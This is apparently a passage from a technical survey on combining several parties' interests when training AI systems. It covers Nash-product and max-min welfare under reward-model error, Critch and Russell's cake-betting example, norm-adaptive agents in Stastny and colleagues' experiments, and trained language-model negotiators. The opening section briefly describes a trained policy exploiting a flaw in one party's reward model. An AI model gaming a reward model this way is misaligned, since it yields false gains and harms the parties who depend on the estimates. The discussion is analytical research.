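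The trainer may also sacrifice another party's real gain for a false one. Here, policy Y exploits a flaw in party 1's reward model.

| Policy | True gains | Estimated gains | Estimated product |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | (0.1, 1) | (0.1, 1) | 0.100 |
| Y | (0.1, 0.7) | (0.15, 0.7) | 0.105 |

Training on the product selects Y, which is worse for party 2 and no better for party 1. An equally weighted sum selects X, by 1.1 to 0.85. But a weighted sum also selects Y if it counts party 1 ten times as heavily as party 2, which is the Nash weight at X. Max-min selects Y too, and would even if party 2's gain from Y fell to 0.11. The problem comes from giving a badly off party high priority when the error is large compared with that party's gain.

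One remedy, used by Zhong and colleagues, is to subtract a margin for uncertainty from each estimate, which gives a lower confidence bound. If all the bounds are positive and every true gain is at least as high as its bound, the true product is at least as high as the one the trainer computes, and no party falls below its disagreement value. But the margin has to be larger where the reward model is less reliable. Subtracting 0.05 from every estimate in the table gives products of 0.0475 for X and 0.065 for Y, so Y's lead grows from 5% to 37%. With margins of 0.01 for X's familiar responses and 0.1 for Y's unusual ones, the products are 0.089 and 0.03, and the trainer correctly selects X.

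More data doesn't correct a mistake that all the raters share. If they consistently prefer confident wrong answers, further comparisons only narrow the margin around the wrong value. A small estimated gain may also be no larger than the margin. If both are 0.05, the lower bound is zero and its logarithm is undefined.

Dividing by each party's possible gain doesn't avoid the problem either. Han and colleagues study a trainer that maximizes the lowest relative improvement using estimated losses. They prove that the result falls short of the best possible by at most a constant times the estimation error divided by the smallest of the parties' possible gains, provided the error is less than a quarter of that gain. If one group can gain at most 0.1, an error of 0.05 is too large for the bound to apply.

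Clamping the gain in the denominator limits the weights and so prevents very large updates, but optimization still tends to keep overestimates. With a floor of 0.1, the weight in the first example stays between 6.7 and 10 instead of rising to 20. Below the floor, the method is linear weighting with a weight of 10, and the result depends on units again because the floor is a fixed number. Clamping the gain inside the logarithm is worse, because a party below the floor then has no influence on the update.

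Linear weighting and max-min need no floor, because their weights don't grow as a gain shrinks. But max-min puts all its weight on the party that appears worst off. If two parties' true gains are 0.10 and 0.12, an error of 0.05 in either estimate can put that weight on the wrong party.

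## Parties who disagree about facts or about fairness

The methods described so far use one set of probabilities for every party and assume everyone accepts the same welfare function. But parties who disagree about the facts can all prefer a policy that will leave one of them with nothing, and systems whose developers disagree about fairness can fail to cooperate at all, even if each was trained to be fair.

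### A bet inside the policy

*Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) gives the example of a robot that will divide a cake between Alice and Bob. Each values a whole cake at 30, half a cake at 20 and no cake at 0. The cake will be red or green, and neither cares which. But Alice is 90% sure it will be red, while Bob is 90% sure it will be green. Each knows what the other believes, and neither has changed their mind.

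If the robot always halves the cake, Alice and Bob each get 20. If the robot gives the whole cake to Alice when the cake is red and to Bob when it is green, each expects $0.9 \times 30 = 27$ by their own beliefs. Both therefore prefer the second policy, which amounts to a bet on the colour.

A robot that looks at the cake and then applies fixed linear weights can't carry out this bet. Let Alice's weight be $r$ and Bob's $1 - r$. Halving the cake scores 20, giving it all to Alice scores $30r$, and giving it all to Bob scores $30(1-r)$. The robot halves the cake if $r$ is between 1/3 and 2/3. Outside that range, it gives the whole cake to the same person whatever the colour. At exactly 1/3 or 2/3, two options tie, but no tie-breaking rule gives both Alice and Bob 27.

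The robot can carry out the bet if its weights depend on what it sees. It multiplies each party's weight by the probability that party assigned to the observed colour. If the weights start equal and the cake is red, they become 0.9 for Alice and 0.1 for Bob.

| Robot's choice | Score if red | Score if green |
|---|---|---|
| All to Alice | 27 | 3 |
| Half each | 20 | 20 |
| All to Bob | 3 | 27 |

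A milder disagreement might not change the decision. If each party were only 60% sure of its colour, the bet would be worth 18 to each of them, and the robot would halve the cake.

### Deriving the weights for two steps

Critch (2017) proved in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* that every Pareto-optimal policy for parties with different beliefs adjusts its weights in this way. In this definition of Pareto optimality, each party uses its own beliefs to judge whether another policy would be better for it.

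Suppose the system observes $o_1$, takes action $a_1$, observes $o_2$ and takes action $a_2$. Let $P_i$ and $E_i$ stand for probabilities and expectations according to party $i$. As before, if the system can choose between policies at random at the start, every Pareto-optimal policy maximizes a weighted sum, here $\sum_i w_i E_i[U_i]$ for some starting weights $w_i$. For a policy that doesn't randomize, this sum equals

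$$\sum_{o_1,\,o_2} \sum_i w_i\, P_i(o_1)\, P_i(o_2 \mid o_1, a_1)\; E_i[U_i \mid o_1, a_1, o_2, a_2].$$

The choice of $a_2$ after a particular history affects only the terms for that history. The best $a_2$ therefore maximizes a weighted sum of the parties' expected utilities in which party $i$'s weight is

$$w_i\, P_i(o_1)\, P_i(o_2 \mid o_1, a_1).$$

Now take the best $a_2$ for every history as given and go back one step. The choice of $a_1$ affects only the terms that contain the observed $o_1$. Adding these up over all possible values of $o_2$ gives

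$$\sum_i w_i\, P_i(o_1)\; E_i[U_i \mid o_1, a_1],$$

where the expectation includes the second observation and the system's best response to it. Party $i$'s weight is therefore $w_i P_i(o_1)$ at the first action, and the second observation multiplies it by $P_i(o_2 \mid o_1, a_1)$. The same argument works for any number of steps.

If the parties share their beliefs, each observation multiplies all weights by the same number, so their ratios never change. Harsanyi's theorem covers this case. When beliefs differ, the weights change as they would under Bayes' rule if the system were working out which party is right about the world. The party that predicts better therefore gains more influence over the system's goals, even though good predictions don't make its wishes more important.

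Suppose a robot divides two cakes in turn, and neither Alice's nor Bob's beliefs about one cake depend on the colour of the other. Whoever correctly predicted the first cake's colour gets all of that cake.

| Colours seen | Alice's weight to Bob's | Second cake |
|---|---|---|
| Red, red | 81 to 1 | All to Alice |
| Red, green or green, red | 1 to 1 | Half each |
| Green, green | 1 to 81 | All to Bob |

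Alice and Bob each expect 54.9 from the two cakes together. Two separate bets would be worth 54 to each of them, and halving both cakes would be worth 40.

### What the product adds

Critch's result doesn't determine the starting weights. As he points out, a policy that serves only one party is also Pareto optimal, and his result doesn't account for what the parties would get without an agreement.

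Nash welfare can fill this gap if the trainer calculates each party's expected gain from that party's own beliefs and maximizes the product of these gains. With disagreement values of zero, the cake bet has a product of $27 \times 27 = 729$, while halving the cake has a product of $20 \times 20 = 400$. No policy can exceed 729, because the two expectations never add up to more than 54. The bet still has the highest product if the fallback is to halve the cake, since each party then expects to gain 7 from betting.

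Once the cake turns out to be red, however, Bob gets nothing. The policy had the highest product of expected utilities, but the product of the utilities that Alice and Bob actually receive is zero, whichever colour appears. A trainer who multiplies the utilities in each outcome before averaging would prefer to halve the cake under any beliefs about the colour, because halving always gives a product of 400.

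Another reason to doubt the bet is that Alice and Bob agree to it only because at least one of them is wrong about the odds. Each expects 27, but the bet gives them 30 between them whatever the true probability of red, while halving the cake gives them 40. If red and green are equally likely, each gets 15 on average, less than the 20 from halving.

A developer can avoid this by using one set of probabilities for everyone. Ordinary reinforcement learning does so automatically, because the trainer estimates every party's return from the same sampled episodes. The parties then can't bet against each other through the policy, but they may all think they could have agreed on a better one.

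### Would the loser keep to the deal?

After the robot sees a red cake, Bob has good reason to want a different policy. Critch and Russell acknowledge that such a contract works only if the parties remain willing to uphold it once the bet is settled. Their theorem assumes that the system follows the agreed policy to the end. They leave for future work the case in which the parties keep some control over the system.

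Suppose Bob can demand retraining after the robot has seen the colour but before it cuts the cake. If the trainer then maximizes the product again from equal weights, the robot halves the cake. Alice can likewise demand retraining if the cake is green. If both foresee this, they value the bet no more than halving the cake from the start. The couple choosing a city had a similar problem when the job they had planned around fell through.

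Smaller stakes can make the deal easier to keep. Suppose that either party can walk away after seeing the colour and get 10, and that the robot can also cut the cake unevenly, with three quarters worth 25 and one quarter worth 10. The robot could give three quarters to whoever predicted the colour correctly and one quarter to the other party, who would then gain nothing by leaving. Before seeing the colour, each party expects $0.9 \times 25 + 0.1 \times 10 = 23.5$, which is less than they expect from the full bet but more than they would get from halving the cake.

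Critch also warns that parties may misstate their beliefs. Suppose the trainer maximizes the product of expected utilities using reported beliefs, with disagreement values of zero. If Alice claims to think both colours are equally likely, she still gets the whole cake when it is red. When it is green, the robot now halves it three quarters of the time and otherwise gives it all to Bob. By her real beliefs, Alice's expected utility rises from 27 to 28.5. Bob's expected utility falls from 27 to 20.25.

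Critch's theorem also assumes that the parties have already learned what they can from each other. If Bob expects green because he has seen the recipe, Alice should change her mind instead of betting against him. Critch suggests she might give up some of her weight in return for his information.

Neither paper trains a system, and the rule would be hard to apply to a language model because the trainer would need each group's probability for everything the model might observe. Comparisons of responses don't provide those probabilities.

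### Systems trained on different ideas of fairness

*Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov et al., 2021) studies what happens when developers train systems separately on different welfare functions and the systems then have to work together. The simplest example is a game in which two players each choose a Bach or a Stravinsky concert. If both choose Bach, player 1 gets 4 and player 2 gets 1. If both choose Stravinsky, each gets 2. If they choose differently, both get nothing.

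| Welfare function | Recommendation | Payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| Sum | Bach | (4, 1) |
| Product | A fair coin toss between the two | (3, 1.5) |
| Minimum | Stravinsky | (2, 2) |

If player 1's developer trains on the sum and player 2's on the minimum, player 1 chooses Bach, player 2 chooses Stravinsky, and both get zero. All three welfare functions rank every outcome in the table above this one.

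Two developers who both choose the Nash product could still fail to coordinate. Their systems must see the same coin toss, because with separate coins they would match only half the time, for average payoffs of (1.5, 0.75). The developers must also use the same disagreement point. If one of them set player 1's disagreement value at 1 instead of 0, that developer's system would play Bach 75% of the time instead of 50%.

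Stastny and colleagues tested this problem in four repeated games. Two of them, the prisoner's dilemma and the Coin Game, have one obvious way to cooperate. In the Coin Game, players collect coins on a grid. A player earns 1 point for any coin, but if the coin is the other player's colour, the other player loses 2 points.

The other two games, the concert game and a modified Coin Game, allow several reasonable compromises. The modified Coin Game has two kinds of coin. Players can collect a "cooperation coin" only by stepping on it together, while only the player of the matching colour can collect a "disagreement coin". The players' total payoff is highest if they always collect cooperation coins, but this benefits one player more than the other. Under a welfare function that rewards equality, the disadvantaged player can sometimes take a disagreement coin instead.

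The researchers used two kinds of learning algorithm:

- LOLA (learning with opponent-learning awareness) has no explicit welfare function. Each agent updates its policy while taking into account how the change will affect the other agent's next update.
- Approximate Markov tit-for-tat, or amTFT, first trains a cooperative policy for both players that maximizes a chosen welfare function. It also trains a punishment policy that minimizes the other player's reward. The agent plays cooperatively until it detects that the other player has defected, then punishes for a time.

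For amTFT, the welfare functions were the sum of returns and the sum minus a penalty for inequality. No agent trained on Nash welfare.

Stastny and colleagues then paired agents from separate training runs. They scored each pair from 0 (failed cooperation) to 1 (the best result under whichever of the two welfare functions rated the pair higher). In the prisoner's dilemma and the original Coin Game, separately trained agents usually cooperated. In the other two games, scores fell slightly when the agents had the same welfare function and sharply when they had different ones.

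### Agents that can change their norm

The problem with amTFT is that it uses only one definition of cooperation. In the concert game, an agent trained to choose Bach doesn't treat the other agent's choice of Stravinsky as a defection, but it has no other policy to try. In the modified Coin Game, an amTFT agent can mistake the other agent's attempt at fairness for a defection and punish it.

Stastny and colleagues therefore gave agents a set of welfare functions. An agent starts with one function and picks again at random from its set if the other agent seems to be following a different one. It punishes only behaviour that no function in its set can explain. The researchers call policies that can follow different norms in different circumstances "norm-adaptive".

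The next table gives the scores of separately trained amTFT agents in the modified Coin Game. Rows show the first player's welfare functions and columns show the second player's.

| First player | Sum | Inequality-averse | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 0.82 | 0.12 | 0.69 |
| Inequality-averse | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Both | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.91 |

The worst pairing scores 0.12. Making the second player flexible raises this to 0.69, and making the first player flexible raises it to 0.91.

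Different welfare functions caused a failure in only one arrangement. Swapping them between the players gives 0.92, probably because the players' roles differ. A disadvantaged player that is averse to inequality takes disagreement coins, and an advantaged player trained on the sum may punish it for this. A disadvantaged player trained on the sum never takes anything that the other player would object to.

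Flexible agents can also resolve the concert game. If two of them keep choosing at random until their choices match, they are equally likely to settle on Bach or Stravinsky. Apart from the rounds lost at the start, their expected payoffs are (3, 1.5), the same as in the Nash solution. This equality depends on the particular game and on both agents choosing with equal probabilities.

### What remains exploitable

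A flexible agent gives in to one that refuses to change. Suppose each player's developer can train either a flexible agent or one that always insists on the player's preferred concert, which is Bach for player 1 and Stravinsky for player 2. The long-run payoffs in the concert game are then as follows.

| | Player 2 is flexible | Player 2 insists |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 is flexible | 3, 1.5 | 2, 2 |
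| Player 1 insists | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |

Each developer does best with an insistent agent if the other's agent is flexible. If both agents insist, both developers get nothing, so a developer facing an insistent agent does best with a flexible one. Flexibility therefore moves the conflict from the agents to the developers, each of whom wants the other to build the flexible agent.

Stastny and colleagues argue that no policy can entirely avoid this tradeoff. Suppose player 2's agent normally cooperates on Stravinsky but gives in often enough for an insistent player 1 to earn more than the 2 it would get by cooperating. Player 1 would then do better by insisting, so cooperation on Stravinsky would no longer be an equilibrium. To avoid being exploited in this way, an agent must therefore ensure that an insistent opponent earns no more than it would under the agent's own norm.

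(The paper states a stronger limit, under which neither player can ever get more than the lower of its payoffs under the two norms. That follows if each agent insists on the norm that favours it, but two agents that each defer to the other's norm can do better in some games.)

Punishment can make a disagreement worse. In a repeated game, an agent could respond to the first departure from its norm by punishing the other agent forever. Two such agents cooperate perfectly if their norms match, but Stastny and colleagues prove that if the norms differ, then under some further conditions each agent eventually gets no more than it could secure against an opponent that only wants to harm it.

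The experiments also made the problem easier than it would be in practice. The agents knew each other's rewards, and the researchers wrote the list of possible norms in advance. Two companies that deploy competing systems might not share their systems' rewards or a list of possible norms.

More recent results show that separately developed language models can negotiate better together than copies of one model. *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard* (2026) reports that when goals conflicted strongly, Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 Mini together reached 79.8% of the best joint result, compared with 68.2% and 63.7% for pairs of the same model. The advantage shrank as the goals became more compatible. But nobody had trained these models on conflicting welfare functions, so the results don't contradict those of Stastny and colleagues.

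### Training a model to negotiate

A developer can also train a language model to find compromises through discussion, without choosing a formula for combining utilities. Anantaprayoon, Babina and colleagues (2026) did this with Qwen3-14B in *Learning to Negotiate*.

They had another language model, Gemini 3 Pro, generate 1,100 dilemmas, from who should get a hospital's last ventilator to what to do about a colleague who takes credit for shared ideas. It also generated 25 pairs of opposing personas, such as one that wants the cheapest option and one that wants the best quality. For each dilemma, training works as follows:

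1. Two copies of the model receive opposing personas. One copy is being trained, and the other is a frozen copy of the current model.
2. They discuss the dilemma for at most seven turns. After each turn, GPT-4o-mini judges whether they have agreed on a concrete plan.
3. If they agree, the copy in training writes a summary of the solution, and GPT-4o-mini scores it from 0 to 5. If they don't agree, the score is zero.
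4. GRPO compares the scores of eight such discussions and makes the contributions to the better ones more likely. The update applies to the discussion and not to the summary.

The score measures "Collective Agency", which the researchers define as the expansion of knowledge, benevolence, power and vitality. The judge is told to reward solutions that advance all four together over compromises in which everyone loses a little.

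A failure to agree can have a large effect on an update. If seven discussions score 4 and one scores 0, the failed one has an advantage of −2.65 and each of the others has an advantage of 0.38. In training, about 3% of discussions failed, with an average advantage of −1.69. Another 25% of the discussions had no effect, because all eight in the group received the same score.

During training, the agreement rate on held-out dilemmas rose from about 91% to 97%, and the average number of turns fell from 2.3 to 1.9. The lowest score in each group rose from about 1.6 to 3.9, while the best scores soon levelled off near the maximum of 5. Training therefore seems to have worked mainly by preventing bad discussions.

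The researchers then asked a different model, GPT-5.2, to compare the negotiation-trained model's solutions with those of two others, the original Qwen3-14B and a model trained for Collective Agency on open-ended questions without negotiation. The table shows how often GPT-5.2 preferred the negotiation-trained model, excluding cases where its choice depended on the order of the answers.

| Compared with | Conflict resolution | Collective Agency on dilemmas | Collective Agency on open questions |
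|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 63.0% | 62.2% | 63.4% |
| Model trained without negotiation | 72.8% | 51.4% | 40.4% |

Scores on tests of mathematics, science and following instructions changed little. The model trained without negotiation was worse at resolving conflicts than the original, winning 41.8% of comparisons with it. But it also had different training questions and scored its own answers, so comparing it with the model trained through negotiation doesn't isolate the effect of negotiating. Anantaprayoon and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell how much of the benefit came from the discussions and how much from practice with dilemmas. They also note that faster agreement may reflect premature compromise.

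The two judges agreed only weakly. They gave identical scores to 28 of the 100 discussions they both scored, and the correlation between their scores was 0.24. Anantaprayoon and colleagues reply that discussions with higher scores from GPT-4o-mini also had higher average scores from GPT-5.2, and that GRPO depends only on the ranking. But the judges can still rank individual discussions differently when the averages rise, and GRPO's advantages depend on the size of the differences between scores as well as the ranking.

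### How this differs from maximizing the product

The score of zero for failure resembles a disagreement point, but the reward isn't Nash welfare. Both copies of the model work towards one shared score, and nobody measures how much each persona gains. Suppose two agreements give the personas utilities of (9, 1) and (5, 5). The products of the utilities are 9 and 25, but if the judge gives both summaries a 4, training treats the agreements as equally good. Training penalizes a failure to agree, but an agreement in which one persona gives up almost everything can still earn the full score.

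In one of the paper's dilemmas, a client tells a therapist about a serious crime for which an innocent person is in prison. One persona wants to protect confidentiality and the other wants justice. The trained model recommends guiding the client towards confessing voluntarily, which satisfies both personas if the client agrees. Maximizing the product would require estimating how likely the client is to refuse and what each persona would then lose.

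Bargaining can in theory lead to the Nash solution without anyone computing it. *Differentiable Normative Guidance for Nash Bargaining Solution Recovery* (2026) cites the result that rational agents who take turns making offers converge to it. But the paper argues that current generative models of negotiation instead reproduce the examples they learned from, which differ systematically from the Nash solution. The convergence result also requires each agent to pursue its own utility, whereas Anantaprayoon and colleagues tell each copy to consider the other's aims and to increase Collective Agency.

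Training agents to bargain can also reduce the number of agreements. *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B as a buyer, a seller or both, and counted a failed negotiation as zero for each side. When information was incomplete, training the seller or both sides lowered the agreement rate by 4 to 16 percentage points and the two sides' total normalized welfare by 0.04 to 0.14. According to the paper, the prices in completed deals therefore overstate what the trained agent gained.

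Learned negotiation has an advantage over a formula because the agents can propose solutions that nobody had listed. The Nash product can only rank options for which someone has estimated each party's utility. A developer could combine the two by letting agents propose several solutions, estimating each party's gain from each, and choosing the one with the highest product.

*Conditional Graph Diffusion for Negotiation Support* (2026) supports a similar division of work. It concludes from earlier studies that training alone doesn't reliably produce fair agreements, and that systems should enforce fairness separately during use. But the studies it cites had mixed results. In one, training for reward made the two sides' outcomes in a negotiation game less equal, while in another, a better sequence of training tasks made them nearly equal again.
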